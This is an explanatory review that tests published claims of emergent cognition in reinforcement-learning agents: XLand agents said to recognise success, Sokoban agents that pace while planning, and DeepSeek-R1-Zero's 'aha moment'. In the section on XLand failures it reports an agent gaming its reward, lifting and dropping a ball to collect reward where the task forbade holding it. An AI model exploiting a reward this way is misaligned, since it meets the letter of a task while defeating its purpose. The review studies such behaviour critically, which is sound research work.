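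In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) changed much more of OpenAI's setup. They let the agents fly, so they left out the ramps and treated flying through a window as equivalent to using one. They increased the difficulty in four levels and rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows. OpenAI's main finding was that agents built forts without any such reward, so this experiment doesn't test that finding. They also compare the 2.3 million steps their agents took to start building forts with 25 million "steps" in the original, but OpenAI's figure was 25 million episodes.

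*AgentGarten* (2026) revisits the game with agents based on foundation models, which have already learned about objects and tools from huge amounts of web data. In highlighted episodes, a hider blocks an entrance with a panel, and a seeker uses a ramp to climb over a wall. In another, a seeker's jump falls short, so it moves the ramp closer and tries again. This looks like an agent correcting its own mistake. Checking that would require counting how often, after a failed jump, the seeker moved the ramp closer, moved it farther away or left it where it was.

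## DeepMind's XLand agents said to experiment and recognise success

In July 2021, two years after OpenAI credited its hide-and-seek agents with using tools, DeepMind credited its XLand agents with knowing when they had succeeded. In a caption in its blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, DeepMind described the agents as experimenting by trial and error, "stopping when they recognise the correct state has been found".

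This claim about self-evaluation rests on one showcased episode and an analysis of the activity inside the agent's neural network. The analysis covers thousands of episodes but doesn't test why the agent stops.

### A world with millions of tasks

XLand is a simulated 3D world of coloured floors at different heights, scattered with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a program generates the landscape and the game for each task. A goal combines simple conditions, such as one object being near another, an object lying on a floor of a certain colour, or the agent holding or seeing something. It can contain alternatives, called options, and the agent needs to satisfy only one. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal holds.

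The agent receives a small first-person image, its goal, its own last action, and information about its movement and whatever it is holding. It does not receive its reward during an episode, so it has to work out from its observations whether the goal holds. It would therefore be interesting if the agent reliably stopped at the right moment.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. From the second on, each generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Agents in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested them on tasks kept out of training, including 42 it had designed by hand.

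### Three episodes

The paper has three "behavioural case studies" of one episode each. Each study shows five captioned moments from the agent's point of view, a graph of the reward the agent predicts, and a diagram of activity in its network.

In the first example, the agent has a goal with three options. One is to get a black pyramid onto the orange floor, and another is to get it next to a yellow sphere. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the orange floor but not the sphere. When the sphere comes into view about 2.5 seconds into the episode, the network's predicted reward for the sphere option jumps, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere. The figure's title describes this as the agent "changing its mind".

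In the second, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp leads there. The program that made the training worlds never produced this situation. The agent moves around, throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab lands partly on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab with a gadget that holds an object still for five seconds, then walks up it to the pyramid.

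The claim about recognising success is based on the third episode. The agent is in an open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The goal is for the black and yellow cubes each to be within a metre of the purple one but not within a metre of each other. The simplest solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushes the cubes together, faces them, and rearranges them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds, it happens upon an arrangement that satisfies the goal, faces the cubes once more, and stops rearranging them.

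Stooke and colleagues do not say how often any of these behaviours occurred, in the main text or the appendices. One appendix lists the 42 hand-made tasks and marks each with a tick if the agent ever scored and a cross if it never did. None of the descriptions matches the three-option goal or the cube puzzle. The closest match for the ramp episode is "Tool Use Climb 1", in which the agent must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor, and it has a cross. That task may use a harder world than the one in the case study. If the world is the same, the agent must have succeeded so rarely that it never scored in the test.

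The blog post shows three clips of agents reaching the purple pyramid in different ways, so the success with the slab was probably not a one-off accident. But the post doesn't give the number of attempts, and three selected successes are compatible with almost any success rate.

### "Confused" and "content"

Much of the psychological interpretation comes from the captions. In the caption for the first episode, the agent "realises" that the sphere option is more viable, and at the end it keeps both objects in view "to ensure it succeeded". But an agent that has just carried one object up to another will usually be facing both of them, whether or not it is checking anything. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent in the third episode as visually inspecting the cubes. An agent also has to face a cube to pick it up, so to support that description they would need to show that the agent looks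 at the cubes for longer than its next move requires.

The graphs make such words look like measurements. They plot the network's value prediction, its estimate of future reward, which is a real output of the network and affects what the agent does. But training raises this prediction for any view that has often come before a reward. Ramps were common in the training worlds, so a slope leading up to a target object is such a view. In the ramp episode, the prediction rises rapidly once the slab is in place, and Stooke and colleagues took this to suggest that the agent "understands that it has found a solution". The prediction would rise in the same way if the agent recognised a ramp but had no idea that it had just made one.

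The team hypothesised that the agent was "confused" at the start of the cube puzzle, based on its behaviour and its value prediction. A low prediction could equally mean that similar observations had seldom led to reward in training.

"Content" refers to a pattern in the diagram of network activity. The pattern looked much the same at the end of the first episode and near the end of the second, and Stooke and colleagues wrote that they recognised it as the sign of a content agent. But in the third episode, the agent stopped shuffling while its internal state and value prediction were "still clearly not content".

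This is a problem for the claim that the agent stops when it recognises success. If the pattern and the prediction show whether an agent has recognised success, then the agent in the main example stopped without recognising it. If they don't, calling the agent "content" in the other two episodes doesn't support the claim. Recognition could still occur elsewhere in the network, and the team's diagrams do mark separately whether the activity resembles that of a rewarding state, but then the agent's apparent mood is not the evidence for recognition.

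### Claims with a denominator

Stooke and colleagues had much better evidence for some of their other claims. They saved 13 checkpoints of the final generation, 10 billion training steps apart, and had every checkpoint play itself and every other, giving 169 pairings. In hide-and-seek and in a version of the game of chicken, each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds, or 169,000 episodes per game.

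In hide-and-seek, which was not part of their training, later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking. In chicken, each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and neither gains anything if both try to dominate. Agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, and dominated more when they faced a very early checkpoint. With 1,000 episodes per pairing, a measured rate is usually within about three percentage points of the true one. But since all 13 checkpoints come from the same generation of one training process, the results don't show whether another run would produce equally cooperative agents.

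A third game tested whether agents avoid conflict. One player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on its floor, while the other needed the yellow one. The first player chose the purple sphere more often as training progressed, even though this did not increase its average reward. The team ran 1,000 episodes per pairing, but all in a single world, so the rates may not apply to other layouts. The purple sphere was also always the peaceful choice, so the later agents may simply have come to prefer purple spheres. The team could check this by swapping the colours.

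The experiment closest to the first case study used 500 tasks, each with a simple, one-condition goal. The team let the agent pursue one goal for half a normal episode, then changed the goal and measured the agent's score over another full episode. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory the team had wiped at the switch, though it had never experienced a change of goal in training.

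This is good evidence that the agent can drop one goal and take up another. But here the experimenters changed the goal, whereas in the case study the goal stayed the same and the agent changed course. The network's design helps the agent do both. It stores what the agent has observed separately from the goal, and Stooke and colleagues say that this is arguably why the agent adapts so easily. It also predicts a value for each option and for the whole goal, and training pushes the agent towards an option if its predicted value is higher than the whole goal's. When the agent in the first episode "changed its mind", it was making a comparison that its designers had built in.

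### Reading success from the network

To find out what the network represents, the team recorded the agent's activity on randomly chosen test tasks. The main text gives the number of episodes as 30,000, but an appendix gives 3,000 episodes with 60 moments from each, or 180,000 moments in total, so the smaller number may be correct.

They then fitted a map of 900 points to the recorded activity, so that moments with similar activity fall on the same or neighbouring points. For each point, they calculated the share of its moments in which the agent's goal held. With a simple rule, one can then guess that a new moment is rewarding if the share at its point is high enough.

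They scored the rule by its balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of rewarding moments guessed correctly + share of other moments guessed correctly)

In a hard task, where the goal is rarely met, a rule that always guessed "not rewarding" would be right most of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent. The team counted a property as present in the network if a rule for predicting it reached at least 80 per cent balanced accuracy. Being in a rewarding state passed this test. So did a stricter property, labelled "rewarding state and knows it", which also required the network to predict correctly every condition in the option that was earning the reward. A property that required the network to have the conditions of all the options right, including those the agent was not pursuing, did not pass.

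This evidence is far stronger than the case studies. It uses a large random sample, every label has a written definition, and the team reported properties that failed as well as those that passed. It supports the conclusion that the network's activity carries information about whether the goal holds.

Training taught the network to detect these conditions, which makes the result less surprising. One part of the network predicts whether each condition in the goal is true, and during training the simulator supplied the correct answers. The network also learned to predict future reward. A goal that holds now will often still hold a moment later, so even an agent that never stopped moving would predict reward better if it detected that its goal held.

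### Representing success and acting on it

The network could register success just before the agent stops without this being the reason it stops. A car's fuel light also comes on shortly before the engine dies, but disconnecting the light would not keep the car running. To show that the agent stops because it judges that it has succeeded, researchers would have to show that the policy uses the information and that using it ends the shuffling.

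An accuracy of 80 per cent would not be enough for the agent to stop only when it had succeeded. The agent takes 7.5 steps per second and spent about 375 steps on the cube puzzle before solving it. If a detector wrongly reported success in 20 per cent of unsuccessful moments, it would have raised about 75 false alarms before then. The network may well contain more accurate information than this simple map can extract, so the figure is not evidence against the claim. But it doesn't explain why the agent waited for the right arrangement.

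The agent very probably does respond to success in a weaker sense. It earns reward for every step on which its goal holds, so once the cubes are in the right place, moving them can only lose reward. Stooke and colleagues noted that ordinary training discourages agents from disturbing things for this reason. An agent could learn to keep still in such situations without being able to evaluate its own work in any further way. Supporting even this weaker claim requires comparing how often the agent stops when the goal holds with how often it stops when it doesn't, and the team reported neither rate.

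This network's design would allow a more direct test, because its predictions about the conditions feed into the part that chooses actions. Researchers could overwrite those predictions without changing the image, for example by making the network register the black and yellow cubes as far apart when the cubes are touching. If the agent then left the cubes alone, and started moving correctly placed cubes when researchers made the opposite change, it would be acting on its own estimate of success. If its behaviour stayed the same, the estimate would probably not be guiding its actions.

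### Where the agents failed

The agent scored in every computer-generated test task that was possible for a human. Scoring required its goal to hold for only one of the 900 steps, so the result can't show whether the agent noticed that it had succeeded. In another task, an agent from the fourth generation had to keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. It lifted the ball and dropped it, collecting reward in the brief moments while the ball fell.

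On the 42 hand-made tasks, the final agent never scored in six. Stooke and colleagues describe three kinds of failure.

- **Chasms.** The agent had to build a ramp across a gap to reach an object. It fell into the gap and could not get out. The training worlds contained no such traps.
- **Several ramps.** The agent failed when it had to build more than one ramp to climb through several floors.
- **Leading another player.** The other player followed the agent around, and the agent had to bring it to a particular floor. To discover this, the agent would have had to try things out and watch how the other player reacted, which, the team wrote, "our agent does not do".

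The last failure is the most relevant to the claim about experimenting. An agent that generally tries things and watches the result might be expected to do so with another player as well as with cubes. Its trial and error in the cube puzzle could instead be a narrower habit of moving objects. After 100 million more training steps, which took about 30 minutes, the agent learned to lead the other player in an easier version of the task. This shows that it could learn the skill with more training, but not that it could discover it within an episode.

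### Other explanations for the shuffling

DeepMind acknowledged in its blog post that it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in XLand. It added that the behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. Counting how often they occur could show whether they are consistent.

Chance and selection alone could produce an episode like the cube puzzle. Suppose an agent shuffles the cubes aimlessly and stops at a time unrelated to their arrangement. If the cubes happen to satisfy the goal 2 per cent of the time, the agent will stop at a solution in about one episode in 50. A team with 500 recordings would have about ten such episodes to choose from.

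Stooke and colleagues suggested an explanation between accident and deliberate experiment. They thought the agent in the ramp episode might have thrown objects around to look for a hidden ramp, or out of a habit of stirring up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. They also described the cube shuffling as a possible fallback for problems the agent can't solve straight away, although the fallback they described still includes checking the result.

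Such a habit might be left over from early training. This is only a hypothesis, which Stooke and colleagues neither proposed nor tested. In the first two generations, they rewarded agents for changing their situation. An agent earned a reward when it satisfied its goal, then another when it undid this, and so on. If r is 1 when the goal holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at step t was

|r(t) − r(t−1)|

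which is 1 only when the goal has just started or stopped holding. The team did this because it made the agents explore much more.

From the third generation on, agents received the ordinary reward. For their first 4 billion steps, they also learned to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, but only on steps that followed an unrewarded one. Each generation could therefore have inherited a habit of moving objects around when the goal isn't met, while the ordinary reward taught it to keep still when the goal is met. Such an agent would look as if it were experimenting until it succeeded. It would still have to tell the two situations apart, so this hypothesis explains where the shuffling came from without ruling out that the agent detects success.

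One objection is that the final generation trained for more than 100 billion steps, which is plenty of time to unlearn a useless habit. But shuffling does little harm when the agent has no reward to lose.

Saved agents from each generation could help test whether the shuffling is left over from early training. If it is, it should be most common in the second generation and become rarer later. If agents instead learned it as a way to solve hard problems, it should become more common or better aimed. Adding objects that are not part of the goal would show how well aimed it is. An agent that is experimenting should mostly move the cubes in the goal, while one that is moving objects indiscriminately should move whatever is closest. The case study could not show this difference because the three cubes were the only objects within reach.

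Stopping needs a separate test. Three cubes in a row can have the purple, yellow or black one in the middle, and only the row with purple in the middle satisfies the goal. Researchers could start episodes with each of these rows and count how often the agent leaves the row alone. An agent that recognises success should keep the correct row and break up the other two, whereas one that stops at any tidy row would treat all three alike. Researchers could then keep the row with purple in the middle but change the goal to require yellow there, and see whether the agent starts moving the cubes again. For either count, they would need to define "experiment, then stop" before watching the episodes.

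### A successor that receives its reward

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), also learns by trial and error. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces a version of XLand in which objects can turn into other objects under rules that may be hidden from the agent. The agent tries the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts. In the paper's illustrated example, it explores, finds a solution and then improves it. In a comparison with trained human players, it adapted about as quickly.

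The comparison with people is much better evidence of learning within an episode than the cube puzzle was, but it measures how fast the agent adapts, not how. The abstract also describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". An agent could improve its score by trying combinations in a fixed order and remembering which one worked, without forming anything like a hypothesis. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the agent's next attempt depends on what the last one revealed about the hidden rules.

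AdA also can't show whether the 2021 agent recognised success. AdA's network receives the previous reward as an input at every step, so it doesn't have to work out from the image alone that it has reached its goal.

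## Sokoban agents that pace before they act

DeepMind did not report how often its XLand agents stopped at a solution or test why they stopped. Other researchers have studied both the frequency and the cause of an odd habit in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks a few steps and returns to where it started. On video, this looks like a person pacing while thinking. The idea that the agent is using this time to think has held up fairly well under testing, unlike the idea that Breakout agents aim for tunnels, which failed when the Toybox team tested it.

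### A puzzle with no way back

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may also block the only corridor to another box. It therefore helps to work out a solution before pushing anything. Most of these studies use levels with four boxes, four targets and an area of 8 by 8 squares to move in.

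In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. The DRC has no built-in model of the rules and, unlike AlphaGo, no built-in procedure for searching through possible sequences of moves. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, with a list of numbers for each square. In the main version, three layers update this memory in turn, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It then carries the memory over to the next move.

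Guez and colleagues judged planning by what an agent can do, not by its inner workings, an approach they called behaviourist. One of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time to think. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept updating its memory from the same picture. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row, performance improved by about 5 per cent. They tested five trained networks, each on the same 5,000 levels. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

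### Counting the cycles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version of the agent and observed how it behaved when they didn't make it wait. Sometimes it walked in a loop without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so training should discourage such detours unless they bring some benefit.

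The team defined a cycle as a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same game state. A program can find cycles in any episode without assumptions about what the agent is thinking. On a set of medium-difficulty levels, they counted 13,702 cycles after merging those that overlapped. Most started within the first five steps of an episode.

The paper does not give the share of episodes that contained a cycle. The set has 50,000 levels, so if the agent played each level once, the share was at most 27 per cent. Some cycles are also unrelated to preparing a solution. When the agent has made a level unsolvable, it goes round in circles until time runs out, and a short clip of that could easily be mistaken for pacing.

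### Standing still instead of walking

If the agent walks in circles because the network needs more time to compute, standing still should work just as well. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with thinking steps, during which the network receives the same picture again and the game ignores its chosen move. Six thinking steps at the start of each level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In a second experiment, the team waited until the agent was about to start a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps on the same path it had followed after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels.

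The detours might instead be a by-product of unfinished plans, which would explain these results almost as well. An agent with a half-formed plan might set off in one direction, revise the plan and turn back. Thinking steps would remove such detours too, because the plan would be ready before the agent moved. In a level the team built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps right, came back and went left.

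A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. The original agent had no way to stay put, so the team trained new agents that did, using three seeds per setting. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, while the total steps spent on both stayed roughly the same. An agent that accepts a penalty to stand still isn't wavering between two routes, so the extra time itself is probably worth the penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that most cycles are "deliberate" and that a small fraction may be accidental.

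### Reading a plan from the network

These experiments don't show what the network computes during the extra time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe took the 32 numbers that a layer stores there and predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the episode, and if so, whether it would push the box up, down, left or right. A second probe predicted the agent's own movements. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

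The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so they also trained probes on the raw board, and those did far worse.

The researchers scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. When they made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, the average F1 rose as the network ran, meaning that the plan the probes read matched the agent's later moves better after more computation.

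Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to study the cycles. Plans improve early in any episode, so the team compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another episode where the agent was not cycling. On hard levels, the plan was worse at the start of a cycle (an F1 of 51 per cent, compared with 68) and then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. The two groups overlapped, which is one reason the team thought some cycles were accidental.

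They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle. Its F1 score was only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for answering "yes" every time. The network therefore seems to hold little information about its own pacing. Training has produced a habit that gives the network more time to compute, but calling the pacing "deliberate" should not imply that the agent knows it is stalling.

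### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, which was the difficulty with the evidence that XLand agents recognise success. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plan and recorded what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. If *g* is the list of numbers stored for a square, and *w* is the list of weights that a probe uses for one of its answers, the intervention is

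g′ = g + w

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with weights from random, untrained probes.

| Layer altered | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
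|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over 200 levels and five probes. The probes differ in their seeds, but all read the same trained agent. The team designed 25 levels and made eight rotated or mirrored versions of each. If the agent treated all eight versions alike, a success rate of 80 per cent would mean 20 levels out of 25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 59 to 93 per cent. Even so, the third layer's results are far above those for random weights.

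In a further experiment, the added numbers improved the agent's play. Simply disrupting the network and pushing the agent off its usual route would not explain this. The experiment used another 200 levels, again made from 25 designs, in which the agent starts near a box at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing this box onto the nearest target blocks the way to a second box. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved the vast majority when given enough thinking steps. Adding the right piece of the plan to its memory also let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, although the success rate depended on the layer.

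Taufeeque and colleagues objected that handmade levels are too easy a test. They tried to change single moves on hard levels from a standard set. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of about 24,000 cases, but editing the plan for the agent's own steps worked in only 7.1 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who kept intervening along a whole route. But a reader who saw only the 98.8 per cent figure would expect much more control over the agent than Taufeeque and colleagues found.

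### Chosen examples beside the totals

The probe scores and success rates are aggregates, but both teams also published selected examples. Bush and colleagues illustrated how plans form with handmade levels, usually five for each pattern, and wrote captions in which the agent "realises" that a route is blocked. They did not count how often the agent drops a bad route in ordinary levels. Their examples also included failures. In two of the five examples where a wall disappears and opens a shorter route, the agent ignores the new route.

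Taufeeque and colleagues described three levels in detail. Thinking steps rescued the first, sped up the second and slowed down the third. Someone who read only these case studies might think the three outcomes were equally common, but the paper also reports how often each occurred with six thinking steps:

- The agent solved 6.9 per cent of levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2 per cent that it had previously solved.
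- It solved 19.0 per cent with a better score than before and 5.3 per cent with a worse one.
- It solved 50.2 per cent with the same score.
- It failed the remaining 16.5 per cent both times.

### Does this count as planning?

Both teams agree that the network stores routes for the boxes, improves them with extra computation and acts on them. Whether that amounts to planning depends partly on the definition. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network's inner workings are a reason not to call it a planner if it imitates one almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues used a stricter definition, in which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three because it rests mainly on the chosen examples.

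In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. They could not find a separate value for each plan in the network. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the amount of work a standard search program needed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

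In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and other members of the same group traced how the network builds its routes. They found that many of its channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, represent movement in a particular direction. The network extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

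The team tested this account by wiping the channels' memory between moves. Wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced the solve rate by 41 per cent, while wiping the 37 channels that don't store routes reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Editing the route channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing through probes. The researchers argued that the earlier probes had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

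They now called the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compared the numbers in the route channels to a value function, which estimates how good each option is. But these numbers don't reflect a route's length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The network usually chooses a shorter route because it finishes connecting that route first. The slides for a talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrases "planning-like capability" and "sort of a value function".

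The remaining disagreement is about whether this competition between routes counts as evaluating plans. The mechanism is more flexible than a fixed habit, but it can fail badly. In one level, the agent keeps swapping two boxes on the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues, who published this example in 2024, observed that such failures are rare.

### Other agents

The mechanism does not seem to be specific to one seed. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others that they had trained separately. Finding them in all five networks is still compatible with a training method that produces them in only 55 per cent of runs. The benefit of extra thinking time also depends on the checkpoint. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported that it appears early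 in training and then slowly fades on easier levels.

Pacing also depends on features that many agents lack. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory on the same game and could read future box movements from it too. But that network starts its computation afresh at every step, so walking in a circle can't help it. Waiting also has to be worthwhile in the game. In Sokoban, each step of a detour loses only a tenth of a point and a hasty push can lose the level, whereas in Breakout the ball keeps moving while the player hesitates. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, proved for a theoretical model that whether training produces "thinking" actions depends on the initial policy. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another network design and another game, but left open whether agents in general can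 learn to plan.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes for the agent's movements to other Sokoban networks with memory. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels. This is consistent with the shallower network continuing to plan while it moves.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did better with probes than with interventions, and missed that the plan grows from both ends. These results support the original analysis, but a study of one checkpoint can't show what other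 training runs would produce.

*Looped Actor* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't need to pace, because it can repeat its internal computation as often as necessary before each move. In episodes it solved, the average number of repetitions rose from 6 to more than 10 as the number of remaining pushes increased from 1 to 19. In episodes it failed, the number of repetitions had no meaningful relationship to difficulty. A video made only from solved levels would show the agent thinking longer about harder positions and leave out the levels where it doesn't.

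## The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A Sokoban agent can gain time to compute by walking in a circle, and a language model can gain it by writing more text, because it runs its network again for every word it adds. So when a model breaks off in the middle of a maths problem, writes "wait" and starts again, it may be using the extra text to find a mistake, or it may be repeating a phrase that was common in its training text.

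In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known example, a transcript in which its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero interrupts itself and writes that this is an "aha moment". Other researchers have since looked for such interruptions in the base model it was trained from, in the training histories of other models, and in a collection of more than a million responses.

### Training on answers that a program can check

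A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, choosing the next token is an action, and one complete response to a question is an episode.

According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team started training from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had only learned to continue text, mostly from web pages and e-books. They gave it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. They told the model in a short instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

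The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared each response with the rest of its group. If rᵢ is the reward for response i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if the response's advantage is positive, and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58.

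Training applies the same advantage to the whole response. If a correct response contains "Wait, let me check", training makes that phrase more likely, whether or not the check helped. Over many questions, a phrase unrelated to success should gain nothing on average. But training also reinforces phrases that correlate with success without causing it.

The training greatly improved the model's results. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (Accounts that follow the first version of the paper, such as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), give the final score as 71.0 per cent.)

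### One transcript out of five million responses

The transcript comes from an "intermediate version" of the model, which means a checkpoint from partway through training. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. After a gap in the printed text, it writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step, goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt breaks off shortly afterwards, before the model gives an answer.

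In its caption to the transcript, DeepSeek writes that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone" and that this was an aha moment for the researchers too. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces the transcript and repeats the remark that the moment was an "aha" for both the model and its observers.

The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, so a reader can't tell what mistake, if any, the model had noticed. One way to finish is to treat the fourth-degree equation as a quadratic in a, which gives the single solution x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model may have done this next, or it may have repeated its earlier steps and got stuck. Evidence of an insight would have to include at least a new approach and a correct answer, and the excerpt contains neither.

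DeepSeek does not explain how it found this response. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, which produced about 5.3 million responses. Even a phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one response would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

### What DeepSeek counted

Besides the transcript, the revised paper reports how often reflective words appeared during training. Three experts listed ten such words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

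This is much better evidence that the model's writing changed, but the responses were also getting longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model's responses with R1-Zero's on the same maths questions. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. If DeepSeek's figure is a raw count per response, longer responses with the same mixture of words could explain the whole rise. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different questions. "But" and "however" are also common in arguments that don't correct anything.

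Longer responses alone can't explain why "wait" went from almost absent to frequent. However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in response length and performance to this change, and the spike in "wait" came at about the same time. Some of the spike may therefore be due to DeepSeek's change, although the word had started to appear before then.

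The paper also uses "aha moment" in two senses. In the caption, it means a point in one response where the model interrupts itself. In the main text, it means a point in training when "wait" suddenly becomes more common. A transcript can illustrate an interruption but can't show a trend in training. The word counts do show one, but only in one training run, so we can't tell from them whether another seed would have produced a similar spike.

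### The same words before training

Liu and colleagues ran the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, using DeepSeek's instruction. They found a fair amount of reflection, which is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning taught the model to reflect. In one response, the base model writes "Aha!" and applies a trigonometric identity. In another, it inserts the stage direction "awkward silence", writes "Wait, I'm overthinking", and tries again.

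Those two responses are also chosen examples, but they only need to show that the base model can write such things. To count responses containing reflection, the researchers searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each response, and counted only those in which both methods found reflection.

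The base model probably picked up the habit from its training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the data included a significant amount of written-out reasoning.

R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model. To find out whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took every question on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight responses. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. The responses with reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions and no more accurate on the rest, which is compatible with a small benefit or none. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, because the researchers compared responses to the same question. They add that reflection may have helped during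 training by leading the model to explore more approaches.

R1-Zero correctly answered most of the questions that the base model got wrong, so the training worked. The comparison only undermines the idea that reflection first appeared during training.

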